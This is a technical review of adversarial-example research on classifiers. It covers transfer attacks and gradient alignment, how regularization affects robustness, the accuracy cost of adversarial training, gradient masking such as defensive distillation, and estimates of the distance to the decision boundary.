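*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) found that the gradients of a surrogate and a target can drift further apart after the first few steps of an attack, and described this as probably a major obstacle to transfer.

It also tested whether differences between the surrogate's and target's gradients cause attacks to fail. A network's input gradient is a product of several terms, including one that records which units are active and one that describes how the loss depends on the network's output. Replacing either term in the surrogate's gradient with the target's greatly improved transfer. An attacker could not do this without access to the target, but the result is evidence that misaligned gradients cause failure and are not just correlated with it.

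Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, attacked networks that identify types of radar jamming. They computed 20-step attacks on one surrogate, a ResNet18, and compared the surrogate's gradient with those of three targets at every step. With all four attack methods tested, alignment rose for roughly the first eight steps, then fell, and levelled off around the eleventh. Measuring alignment only at the original signal would not have shown these changes.

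Tracking alignment along the path did not identify the better attack either. The researchers compared their own method, SSTA, with an existing one, VMI-FGSM. SSTA splits the signal into segments, distorts them at random and averages the resulting gradients. VMI-FGSM uses gradients at nearby points to stabilize each step. After alignment levelled off, it was almost always higher for VMI-FGSM. But SSTA fooled a DenseNet target in 96% of cases, against 78% for VMI-FGSM, and a Conformer target in 59%, against 42%.

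Xing and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss. In their view, VMI-FGSM finds narrow peaks where the two models happen to agree, while SSTA finds broader regions that other models are more likely to share. The alignment curves cannot confirm this explanation. A simpler possibility is that SSTA, which follows a different path from VMI-FGSM, passed through regions where the target's gradient was larger and so gained more from each step.

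The experiment does not contradict the digit results, because it compares two attacks on one surrogate, whereas Demontis and colleagues compared many surrogates under one attack. Its alignment curves also come from only 32 signals, all of which the surrogate had classified with complete confidence, and the results might differ for signals closer to the decision boundary.

### Sensitivity maps as an alternative to the cosine

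Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that the cosine is poorly suited to adversarially trained models. The gradients of these models are close to zero at most pixels, and the researchers object that the cosine nevertheless treats every pixel as an active contributor. They propose to replace each gradient with a sensitivity map, which has one entry per pixel and colour channel:

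mapᵢ = 0 if |gᵢ| ≤ τ, and sign(gᵢ) otherwise

Here g is the model's input gradient and τ is a threshold, which they set to 10⁻⁵. The similarity of two models is the cosine between their maps, averaged over images. This measure resembles the sign cosine that Jiang and Chen use for l-infinity attacks, but ignores very small entries.

The objection to the cosine is only partly convincing, because a pixel with a near-zero gradient also contributes almost nothing to the cosine. The map removes differences in size among the larger entries, which makes sense for an l-infinity attack, although it also depends on the scale of the gradient. Multiplying all of a model's gradients by ten leaves the cosine unchanged but can push many more pixels over a fixed threshold.

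Ignoring small entries can also be misleading. In the earlier example, the surrogate gradient is (10, −0.1), the target gradient is (3, 4), and the transferred l-infinity attack lowers the target's loss. With a threshold of 1, the maps are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their similarity is 0.71. If the two models swap roles, the similarity is still 0.71, but the transferred attack achieves 98% of the white-box rise in loss.

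Wang and colleagues compared four ordinary and four adversarially trained image classifiers with different architectures. Map similarity was positive between adversarially trained models and close to zero for any pair that included an ordinary one. The error ratio followed the same pattern under an l-infinity budget of 4 on a 0-255 brightness scale. It ranged from about 0.10 to 0.32 between different adversarially trained models, but was only about 0.01 from an ordinary ResNet-50 to an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

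Absolute transfer rates between adversarially trained models averaged just 5.8%. The ratios are higher because even white-box attacks fooled these models only 14% to 42% of the time.

These results show that map similarity separates two broad groups of models, but they don't show that it predicts transfer better than the cosine does. The study does not report how well the cosine predicts the same transfer rates, or any correlation within either group. It computed map similarity on 100 images and transfer on 500, so the number of images is less of a concern than in the radar experiment. The number of models is a bigger limitation, because the comparison between the groups uses only eight classifiers.

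A second version of the map covers purifiers, defences that try to remove perturbations from an image before it reaches the classifier. Some purifiers are random or have no usable gradient, so this version is computed by adding random noise to the image and recording how the purifier's output changes at each pixel. A pixel is marked 0 if the output barely changes, −1 if it changes in the same direction regardless of the sign of the noise, and +1 otherwise, which means an attacker can still exploit that pixel.

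All pairs of purifiers had positive map similarity, but this did not guarantee transfer. Attacks computed through a simple averaging filter fooled a classifier protected by the diffusion-based purifier DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. Attacks computed through a lightweight diffusion purifier succeeded 63.6% of the time against DiffPure and 94.2% against the averaging filter. Wang and colleagues suggest that the averaging filter leaves too many pixels open to attack, so perturbations computed through it rely partly on changes that a stronger purifier removes. They therefore recommend a surrogate with few sensitive pixels. The number of sensitive pixels is a property of the surrogate alone, and a symmetric similarity score cannot capture it.

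## Why do strongly regularized targets resist attacks, and what does that cost in accuracy?

Strong regularization shortens a model's input gradient and moves its decision boundary away from the data, so a white-box attacker needs a larger perturbation. In the digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues, strong regularization lowered the error rate under white-box attack for linear SVMs, neural networks and three other kinds of classifier. It helped much less against transferred attacks, because the gradients of regularized targets also align better with those of surrogates. Accuracy barely fell on the digits, but it fell more for some malware detectors and for image classifiers trained to resist attacks.

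### How regularization shrinks the input gradient

A linear SVM chooses its weights to minimize

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

The sum is the hinge loss over the training set, which penalizes every example unless its score is at least 1 on the correct side of zero. With n training examples, all-zero weights would give a training objective of Cn. Training finds weights whose objective is no higher than this, so ‖w‖ is at most √(2Cn). For the 5,900 training digits, this limit is about 1,086 at C = 100 and 11 at C = 0.01. The actual ‖w‖ may be much smaller, but lowering C never increases it. For an l2 attack on a linear classifier, ‖w‖ is also the gradient size S.

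A ridge classifier mostly shrinks weights along directions in which the training images hardly differ. It multiplies the ordinary least-squares weight along each principal direction of the data by s/(s + α), where s measures how much the training data vary in that direction and α is the strength of the penalty. Raising α from 1 to 10 reduces this factor from 0.5 to 0.09 where s is 1, but only from 0.999 to 0.99 where s is 1,000.

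Regularization helps a linear classifier resist attacks because it turns the decision boundary as well as shortening the gradient. A shorter gradient alone does not protect the classifier, since scaling down all the scores leaves the boundary where it was. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) explains the effect of regularization by writing the score as ‖w‖ times the signed distance d(x) from the boundary, so that the hinge loss becomes max(0, 1 − ‖w‖·y·d(x)).

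If ‖w‖ is large, this loss is zero for almost every correctly classified example, and training concentrates on the few examples on the wrong side. The boundary tilts to accommodate them, even if that brings it close to many others. If ‖w‖ is small, every example scores below 1 and contributes to the loss, so training maximizes the average distance from the boundary. For two classes of equal size, Tanay and Griffin show that

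average distance = ½ × distance between the class means × cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and the line joining the two class means. Strong regularization turns w towards that line.

An SVM with an RBF kernel has no single weight vector over the pixels. Its score is a sum over training examples, f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b, and Biggio and colleagues give the gradient:

∇f(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) (x − xᵢ)

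Training keeps every coefficient αᵢ between 0 and C, so one training example can add at most C√(2γ/e) to the gradient's length. With γ = 0.01, the value in both of Demontis and colleagues' RBF models, this maximum is 0.086 at C = 1 and 8.6 at C = 100. The gradient itself grows less than a hundredfold because examples that are easy to fit need coefficients well below C. Doubling the kernel's width, which *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017) defines as √(2/γ), would halve the maximum.

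In a neural network, the gradient is a product of the weights in successive layers and the slopes of the units between them. Weight decay shrinks the weights in every layer. Halving every weight in a network with two hidden layers, like those in the digit experiments, would reduce each product of weights to an eighth. As with linear models, this helps only if the scores shrink less than the gradient.

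Training can also penalize the input gradient directly by adding its length to the loss. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) tests this on ImageNet with a Swin Transformer, a large image classifier. The penalty uses the l1 length, the relevant measure of gradient size for an l-infinity attack. The network was trained without attacked images and classified 51.58% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, with a budget of 4/255 of the brightness range. State-of-the-art adversarial training reached 56.12%.

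### The link between SVM regularization and robustness

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) prove in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that regularizing an SVM by penalizing ‖w‖ is equivalent to training it against an adversary who moves the training examples.

The adversary may move any of the examples, as long as the lengths of all the moves add up to at most c. Moving one example by a distance t raises its hinge loss by at most t‖w‖, so the whole budget can add at most c‖w‖, however the adversary divides it. Spending all of it on one misclassified example achieves this maximum, because the hinge loss of such an example is already above zero and rises in a straight line. This gives

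worst-case hinge loss = ordinary hinge loss + c‖w‖

Minimizing the right-hand side amounts to training a regularized SVM. The usual SVM penalizes ‖w‖² instead of ‖w‖, but Xu and colleagues note that the two versions are equivalent after a change in c.

The proof assumes that no linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly. If one did, the adversary might have to use part of the budget before causing any loss. With an RBF kernel the training examples are always separable, so c‖w‖ is only an upper limit on the damage. The kernel version also concerns moves in the kernel's feature space, but these include the moves caused by small changes to the input. At γ = 0.01, a pixel change of length 1 moves an image by only 0.14 in that space.

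A more important limitation for evasion is that the training examples share one budget. With 5,900 digits, c = 1 covers moving one image by 1, or moving all of them by about 0.00017 each. An evasion attacker has the full budget for every image. The matching worst-case loss for each example is max(0, 1 − y·f(x) + ε‖w‖), which requires a much wider margin. Xu and colleagues reasonably regard separate budgets as too conservative for ordinary noise, but separate budgets describe evasion accurately. The theorem gives good reason to expect regularized SVMs to be more robust, but it doesn't guarantee any particular error rate at ε = 1.

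The penalty must also use the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation, so the usual l2 penalty matches l2 attacks. Against an attacker with an l1 budget, the penalty would be on the largest absolute weight.

### White-box and transferred attacks on the digits

The table shows how often each digit classifier made errors at an l2 budget of 1. The transferred attacks come from a low-complexity linear SVM trained on all the surrogate data, and the last column shows that SVM's gradient alignment with each target. Each cell gives the value for the high-complexity target first and the low-complexity target second.

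| Target | White-box error | Transferred error | Alignment with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96%, 19% | 28%, 14% | 0.32, 0.88 |
| Logistic regression | 89%, 60% | 26%, 22% | 0.42, 0.63 |
| Ridge classifier | 100%, 83% | 19%, 17% | 0.26, 0.50 |
| RBF SVM | 17%, 10% | 7%, 7% | 0.68, 0.83 |
| Neural network | 31%, 21% | 13%, 14% | 0.67, 0.79 |

Under white-box attack, the low-complexity model did better in all five families. Demontis and colleagues report a p-value below 0.01 for each family, which with ten repetitions means the low-complexity model did better every time. It also had the smaller average gradient in each family.

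Gradient size does not rank models from different families. High-complexity logistic regression has the largest gradients of all ten models, yet the high-complexity ridge classifier made more errors. This is expected because the algorithms' scores are on different scales.

Leaving aside pixel limits, a white-box attack fools a linear classifier whenever the image is within ε of the boundary. The error rates at ε = 1 therefore imply that about 96% of the images were either within a distance of 1 of the high-complexity linear SVM's boundary or already misclassified, compared with 19% for the low-complexity SVM.

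The advantage of strong regularization was much smaller under transfer. It fell from 77 percentage points to 14 for the linear SVM, from 29 to 4 for logistic regression and from 17 to 2 for the ridge classifier. For the RBF SVM it disappeared, and the low-complexity neural network did slightly worse than the high-complexity one. Averaging over all ten surrogates gives a similar result. The error rate was 18% for the high-complexity linear SVM and 9% for the low-complexity one, while the other model families showed differences of about two points or less.

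### Why better alignment offsets smaller gradients

Regularization probably makes a target less sensitive but also makes its gradient easier to imitate, and these effects partly cancel. Both could follow from the mechanism Tanay and Griffin describe. Turning w towards the line between the class means moves the boundary away from the images. Different samples of digits have similar class means, so when a surrogate is trained on other data, its w will tend to turn the same way.

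Swapping the surrogate and the target barely changes their alignment, so it separates the two effects. The next table shows the results of this swap for the high- and low-complexity models of each family, again at a budget of 1.

| Learning algorithm | Alignment | Error of high-complexity target, low-complexity surrogate | Error of low-complexity target, high-complexity surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
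| Linear SVM | 0.32 to 0.35 | 28% | 5% |
| Logistic regression | 0.35 to 0.37 | 18% | 9% |
| Ridge classifier | 0.27 to 0.28 | 21% | 7% |
| RBF SVM | 0.75 | 8% | 6% |
| Neural network | 0.68 | 13% | 10% |

With alignment held nearly constant, the low-complexity target is more robust in every family. For the linear SVM, its error rate is 5%, compared with 28% for the high-complexity target. When the surrogate is also a low-complexity linear SVM, alignment with the low-complexity target rises to 0.88 and that target's error rate rises to 14%. Better alignment therefore cancels only part of the low-complexity target's advantage.

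According to the first-order formula, a transferred l2 attack with cosine R and budget ε should cause as many errors on a linear target as a white-box attack with budget ε × R. At ε = 1, the low-complexity surrogate's attack should therefore match a white-box attack with a budget of 0.32 against the high-complexity SVM and 0.88 against the low-complexity one.

In these data, the product of an attack's budget and its alignment with the target predicts the error rate well. High-complexity logistic regression has an alignment of only 0.18 with the high-complexity SVM, so its attack with a budget of 5 should be equivalent to a white-box attack with a budget of 0.9. It causes an error rate of 94%, close to the 96% of a white-box attack with a budget of 1. Two other attacks, on the low-complexity SVM, have almost the same product of alignment and budget (0.35 × 5 and 0.88 × 2) and cause similar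 error rates of 72% and 70%.

The remaining advantage disappears at larger budgets. With a budget of 2, attacks from the low-complexity SVM cause error rates of 80% and 70% on the two linear SVMs, and 82% and 81% on the two logistic classifiers. With a budget of 5, they cause an error rate of 100% on all ten models. Some advantage remains at this budget if the attacker chooses a poor surrogate, such as the high-complexity SVM, but a defender cannot count on the attacker doing so.

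### Weaker protection for malware detectors

Strong regularization also made the Android detectors much harder to evade for an attacker with full knowledge of them. When the attacker could add five features, the white-box evasion rate fell from 98% to 27% for the linear SVM, from 99% to 34% for the ridge classifier and from 49% to 17% for the RBF SVM.

Against attacks transferred from the low-complexity linear SVM, low complexity gave a clear advantage only in the linear SVM family, where the evasion rate was 24% for the low-complexity detector and 49% for the high-complexity one. In each of the other four families, the attacks evaded the low-complexity detector slightly more often, partly because some of these detectors already missed more unmodified malware. After subtracting those misses, the rates for the linear SVMs are 12 and 36 percentage points, and the two detectors in each of the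 other families differ by no more than two points. Alignment with the surrogate was again higher for the low-complexity target in all five families.

Biggio and colleagues found an exception even among white-box attacks. Adding a few keywords to malicious PDF files was enough to evade their linear SVM, whatever the value of the regularization parameter C. One possible reason is a mismatch of norms, since an attacker who adds a few keywords exploits the largest weights, while the SVM penalizes the sum of all the squared weights.

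### When regularization reduces accuracy

The digit classifiers mislabelled 1% to 3% of unattacked images. The linear SVM's error rate was 2% at low complexity and 3% at high complexity, while the neural network's was 2% at low complexity and 1% at high complexity. Classifiers with similar accuracy on unattacked images can still differ fivefold in their error rate under attack. These results don't show that regularization never reduces accuracy, because Demontis and colleagues chose settings that gave similar accuracy.

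*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) explains that tilting a boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary has almost no effect on how the classifier labels them. Suppose the first of two features is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the second is always 0. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 10) then give every example the same score, but the distance from each example to the boundary is 1 with the first set of weights and about 0.1 with the second. A penalty on large weights removes the useless 10 without reducing accuracy.

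Once the useless weights are gone, a stronger penalty starts to remove useful ones, and the model underfits. In the extreme case all the weights are zero, so the gradient is zero and no attack can change the label. But the model also gives every input the same label, so it is wrong half the time on two balanced classes.

Demontis and colleagues plot the early part of this process for a neural network on the digits. As they raised weight decay from 0 towards 1, the average gradient shrank and the error rate fell under an attack with a budget of 0.3. A model's error rate under attack is at least as high as its clean error rate, so the gain in robustness outweighed any underfitting. The low-complexity network in their main experiments uses a weight decay of only 0.01, close to the start of this curve.

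Tanay and Griffin took regularization much further with linear SVMs. For each pair of digits they trained 81 models, with a penalty ranging from 0.1 to 10 million. Training error was lowest with a weak penalty, the average distance to the boundary was greatest with a strong one, and test error was lowest in between. At the strongest setting, the SVM for 1s and 8s made very many errors, even on its training images. They attribute these errors to the boundary's position, because the average distance depends only on the direction of the weight vector w, and maximizing it does not ensure that the boundary lies midway between the classes.

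At more ordinary settings, the low-complexity malware detectors missed more unmodified malware than the high-complexity ones. The low-complexity neural network missed 11%, compared with 5% for the high-complexity one. For the RBF SVMs, the figures were 8% and 5%. An operator who chose the simpler network would miss more than twice as much unmodified malware and would gain little against an attacker with a good surrogate.

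### The cost of adversarial training

Training methods designed for robustness reduce clean accuracy more on harder image tasks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard with ordinary models. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, first for models with the same or a related architecture, then for exact matches only. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

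| Images and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Difference from ordinary models | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points | −7.9 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points | −14.0 points |

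Only two robust models have higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, by at most 0.4 points. The averages include old and weak models, but the best robust models are also less accurate. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the l-infinity budget has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model of any architecture.

These differences only roughly measure the accuracy lost to robustness. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections, so the training recipes differ, and about half of the comparisons use a related architecture instead of the same one. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models under the l-infinity budget also trained on extra data. If their ordinary counterparts did not, the true loss is probably larger.

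Penalizing the gradient may reduce accuracy slightly less than adversarial training does. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, a Swin Transformer trained with the penalty was slightly more accurate on clean images than an adversarially trained one, and its training took 60% as much computation. But it was less robust, so the penalty may only strike a different balance between accuracy and robustness.

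### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Some researchers argue that robustness and accuracy conflict by nature. Their best-known example comes from Tsipras and colleagues. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) informally explains it, a classifier can be very accurate by combining many weak features, but a robust classifier has to ignore them.

Suppose one feature equals the true label, +1 or −1, for 95% of inputs and has the opposite sign for the rest. Another 10,000 features each equal 0.03 times the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each is almost useless alone, but their sum averages 300 times the label with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.06 can shift the average of every weak feature from 0.03 times the label to −0.03 times the label. The sign of the sum is then wrong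 99.9% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, so a robust classifier must rely on it, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

No classifier can avoid the conflict between robustness and accuracy on such data, because the attack gives the weak features of each class exactly the distribution that those of the other class had beforehand. Photographs may or may not have this structure.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that accuracy and robustness are not inherently in conflict. In four datasets, they measured the l-infinity distance between each training image and the nearest one from another class. The smallest distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212, about seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031. In a dataset of house numbers it was 0.094, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

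If examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that no perturbation smaller than r can fool. For two classes, Yang and colleagues construct it as

f(x) = (distance to the nearest negative example − distance to the nearest positive example) / 2r

Every example has a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and the score changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance, so an attacker must move an input by at least r to reach the boundary. The same combination of a small gradient and a large enough starting score protects a regularized target.

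Using the formula requires knowing every possible image of each class, but a learner has only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists but the available data are not enough to learn it. A linear classifier still easily learns to be 100% accurate on clean inputs, because one fragile feature always reveals the label. The three most robust training methods that Yang and colleagues tested had large gaps between training and test accuracy, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gaps for two of them. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy, but a shortage of data could also explain the gaps. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists additional unlabelled data among the ways to reduce the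 conflict between robustness and accuracy, which fits the data-shortage explanation.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is limited if the classifier can take any shape. It compares the most robust boundary with the one that makes the fewest errors on clean inputs. Under mild conditions on the data, the distance between the two is at most proportional to √ε, or to ε if the clean boundary is smooth. This limits how far the boundary moves, but it only indirectly limits how many more errors the classifier makes.

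The theorem's guarantee for finite samples requires the number of examples to grow at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d), where d is the number of features. For a digit image with 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 10¹¹⁷⁶ examples. The theorem is good evidence that robustness and accuracy don't have to conflict in principle, but it gives no reason to expect an image classifier with both from any realistic training set.

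Morris and colleagues also discuss an example from Nakkiran in which no linear classifier can be both robust and accurate, because linear classifiers are too simple for the task. A defender would need a more complex model on such problems, but on the digits, where simple models already fit well, lowering complexity improved robustness with almost no loss of accuracy.

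## When does a small input gradient fail to mean resistance?

A small gradient can come from the scale of a model's scores or from very confident predictions, and neither moves the decision boundary. It can also be a sign of gradient masking, where a model's gradients are of little use to an attacker even though adversarial inputs exist nearby. Measures that estimate the distance to the boundary are more reliable than gradient size, but they take more computation and have their own weaknesses.

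### The scale of the scores

Rescaling a model's scores changes its gradient but not its labels, so an attacker needs to know how large the gradient is relative to the margin, y·f(x), which is the score on the correct side of zero:

margin-normalized gradient size = ‖∇f(x)‖ / (y·f(x))

The norm is again the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. Rescaling multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same number, so it doesn't change the ratio. For a linear classifier, 1 divided by this ratio is exactly the distance to the boundary.

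### Confident predictions and the logistic loss

Many classifiers train with the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), or with cross-entropy, its extension to several classes. As the model becomes more confident of the correct label, this loss flattens out. The size of its input gradient is

‖∇f(x)‖ / (1 + e^(y·f(x)))

which is the score's gradient multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the wrong label.

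The table compares two linear classifiers with the same boundary. One has weights ten times as large as the other's.

| | Large weights | Small weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 10 | 1 |
| Score | 5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the wrong label | 0.0067 | 0.378 |
| Size of the loss gradient | 0.067 | 0.378 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The same perturbation, slightly longer than 0.5, fools both classifiers. Yet the classifier with large weights looks more than five times as resistant if we compare loss gradients, and ten times as vulnerable if we compare score gradients.

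Averaging the gradient over test points can also mislead, because the logistic loss stays steep where the model is wrong. Suppose that 3% of the points lie 0.5 on the wrong side of the boundary and the rest lie 0.5 on the correct side. At the misclassified points, the loss gradient is 9.93 for the large weights and 0.62 for the small ones. The averages are then 0.36 and 0.38, so the two classifiers look about equally resistant, but about four fifths of the large-weight classifier's average comes from points that are already misclassified and need no attack.

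Differences in scale are also a likely reason Demontis and colleagues can compare gradient size only within one learning algorithm. Training a ridge classifier pushes the score of every training example toward +1 or −1. Training a logistic regression can keep lowering the loss by moving the scores of correctly classified examples further from zero, and only the penalty on large weights limits this. Large gradients therefore tend to come with large margins. This would explain why the logistic model with the largest gradients in the digit experiments was not the most vulnerable. Loss saturation cannot explain it, because saturation would have made the logistic model's gradients smaller on confidently classified digits.

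Comparing only classifiers that use the same algorithm does not remove the problem entirely. Both classifiers in the table could be logistic regressions, one weakly regularized and one strongly.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of gradient masking is defensive distillation, proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). A classification network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Defensive distillation divides the logits by a temperature T during training. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, uses its output probabilities to label the training images, and trains a second network of the same design on those labels at the same temperature. The defender sets T back to 1 when putting the second network into use.

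In the first tests, distillation at T = 100 cut the success rate of an attack that changes a limited number of pixels from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy hardly changed. The gradients almost vanished too, with a mean size below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. The researchers took this as a sign that distillation had made the network smoother and less sensitive.

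Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect largely to the size of the logits. A network whose logits are divided by 100 in training learns to make them about 100 times as large, and they are no longer divided when the network is in use. The absolute values of its logits summed to 482 on average, against 5.8 for an ordinary network. This put the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradients of the output vanished. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 again before computing the gradient and made two minor changes to the attack. It then fooled the distilled network on 96.4% of digits and an ordinary network on 86%.

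*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) used stronger attacks, computed from the logits, that always succeeded against distilled networks. On digits, the average l2 change needed to produce a chosen wrong label was 2.2 for distilled networks and 1.76 for ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.60 and 0.33. Distillation may therefore have helped a little, but far less than the tiny gradients suggested. Across temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and the l2 change needed on digits was only −0.05. Rescaling is not the whole explanation, because dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and the researchers could not explain why.

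Masking can also arise by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to tell filled bubbles on ballot papers from empty ones. The gradient at the first step of the attack was exactly zero on a ResNet-20 for all 500 filled and all 500 empty bubbles tested, but it was never zero on a linear SVM. The ResNet was so confident that 32-bit arithmetic rounded its gradients to zero, and an attack loss based on the difference between the logits solved the problem. The zeros were not evidence of how robust the ResNet was. They also didn't show that it was weaker than the SVM, which was the most vulnerable of the six models in tests with printed and scanned ballots.

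### Why a transferred attack can beat a white-box one

An attacker can get around masked gradients by computing the attack on a surrogate whose gradients are still useful. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) tested this on digit networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. Fast gradient sign attacks failed when computed on the distilled network itself, but attacks computed on an undistilled surrogate succeeded at every temperature.

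*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* confirmed this with attacks that continue until the wrong class leads by a chosen number of logit units on the surrogate. A lead of about 20 was enough for nearly every attack to transfer between two ordinary networks, but a distilled target required 40.

The same pattern appeared in an adversarially trained network. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* trained a digit network on one-step attacks that changed each pixel by 0.15, then attacked it with changes of 0.3. White-box attacks, computed on the network itself, succeeded 10.12% of the time, and transferred attacks succeeded 38.54% of the time. Training with changes of 0.3 lowered these rates to 0.91% and 1.31%. Attacking this second network with changes of 0.4 raised them to 29.56% for white-box attacks and 10.30% for transferred ones. Training with small changes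 had apparently flattened the loss only very close to each image.

If a transferred attack beats a white-box attack, the white-box search has missed perturbations that exist, and its error rate makes the target look safer than it is. A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, including training a surrogate, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best transferred attack. In Demontis and colleagues' study, no transferred attack beats the white-box attack at a budget of 1 across the 100 pairs of digit classifiers.

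Small gradients can hide a vulnerability even when a transferred attack does only slightly better than a white-box one. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020), a one-step white-box attack left a network with 14.04% accuracy and a transferred one left it with 13.22%. That 0.8-point difference would be weak evidence on its own, but it is supported by the gradients, which measured about 2.07 on images where the white-box attack succeeded and 0.034 where it failed. On an image where only the transferred attack worked, following the surrogate's gradient easily raised the target's loss. The image was still vulnerable, even though its small gradient correctly predicted that the white-box attack would fail.

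Masking also makes gradient alignment less reliable as a measure. If the target's gradient is exactly zero, its cosine with the surrogate's gradient is undefined, and if rounding errors dominate the gradient, the cosine means little.

### How evaluators check for masking

Researchers now routinely test defences with AutoAttack, and *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls this an unwritten rule. Three of AutoAttack's four methods use gradients. One of these three replaces cross-entropy with a ratio of logit differences, so rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss. The fourth method, Square, only queries the model's outputs. It should normally be the weakest, so a strong result for Square suggests gradient masking.

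Many evaluators also go through a list of checks that Athalye and colleagues proposed in 2018. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports these results for its own defence:

| Expected if the gradients are informative | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Many steps do more damage than one | 76.81% after 1 step, 44.83% after 40 |
| White-box attacks beat transferred ones | 44.83% white-box, 70.13% transferred |
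| A larger budget does more damage | 44.83% at 8/255, 8.12% at 64/255 |
| A practically unlimited budget always succeeds | 0% |

The researchers also tried 100,000 random perturbations on images that had survived the gradient attack, and none of them worked.

Passing such checks makes masking less likely but cannot rule it out. A transferred attack may be weak only because the surrogate's gradients are poorly aligned with the target's. *Fluently Lying* (2026) argues that an object detector's gradients are not masked because white-box attacks affected it strongly and transferred attacks had almost no effect. The strong white-box effect is good evidence that the gradients are informative, but the failed transfer adds little.

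Attacks that don't use gradients can also fail if they rely on the model's probabilities. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, made a classifier of film reviews overconfident by rescaling its logits after training. This changed none of its decisions, so its accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 88.96%, but its accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, rose from 17.82% to 54.35%. The improvement largely disappeared when the attacker rescaled the logits again, so Raina and colleagues recommend that every evaluation include this step. The Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) avoids the problem by using only the final label, and also defeats defensive distillation.

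Researchers still base some claims of robustness on gradient attacks. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that a high training temperature makes image classifiers much more robust to gradient-based attacks. Masking could produce the same result. But some of the gain may be real, because Raina and colleagues corrected for scale and still found that a higher training temperature made text classifiers more robust.

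### Estimating the distance to the boundary

The cheapest alternative to gradient size is DeepFool's estimate, the margin divided by the size of the score's gradient. With several classes, the margin is the difference between the logits of the predicted class c and a rival class j:

estimated distance = smallest value over j of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇(f_c − f_j)(x)‖

This estimate takes one gradient computation per rival class. Because it uses logits, rescaling or a saturated loss affects it only through rounding errors. But it assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way to the boundary. For example, a model with one feature and the score f(x) = 1 − 4x² has a score of 0.96 and a slope of size 0.8 at x = 0.1, so the estimated distance is 1.2. The boundary is actually at x = 0.5, only 0.4 away.

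A local Lipschitz bound avoids this error by using the steepest gradient anywhere within a radius r of the input:

L = largest value of ‖∇(f_c − f_j)(x′)‖ for x′ within r of x

distance to the boundary with class j ≥ the smaller of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L and r

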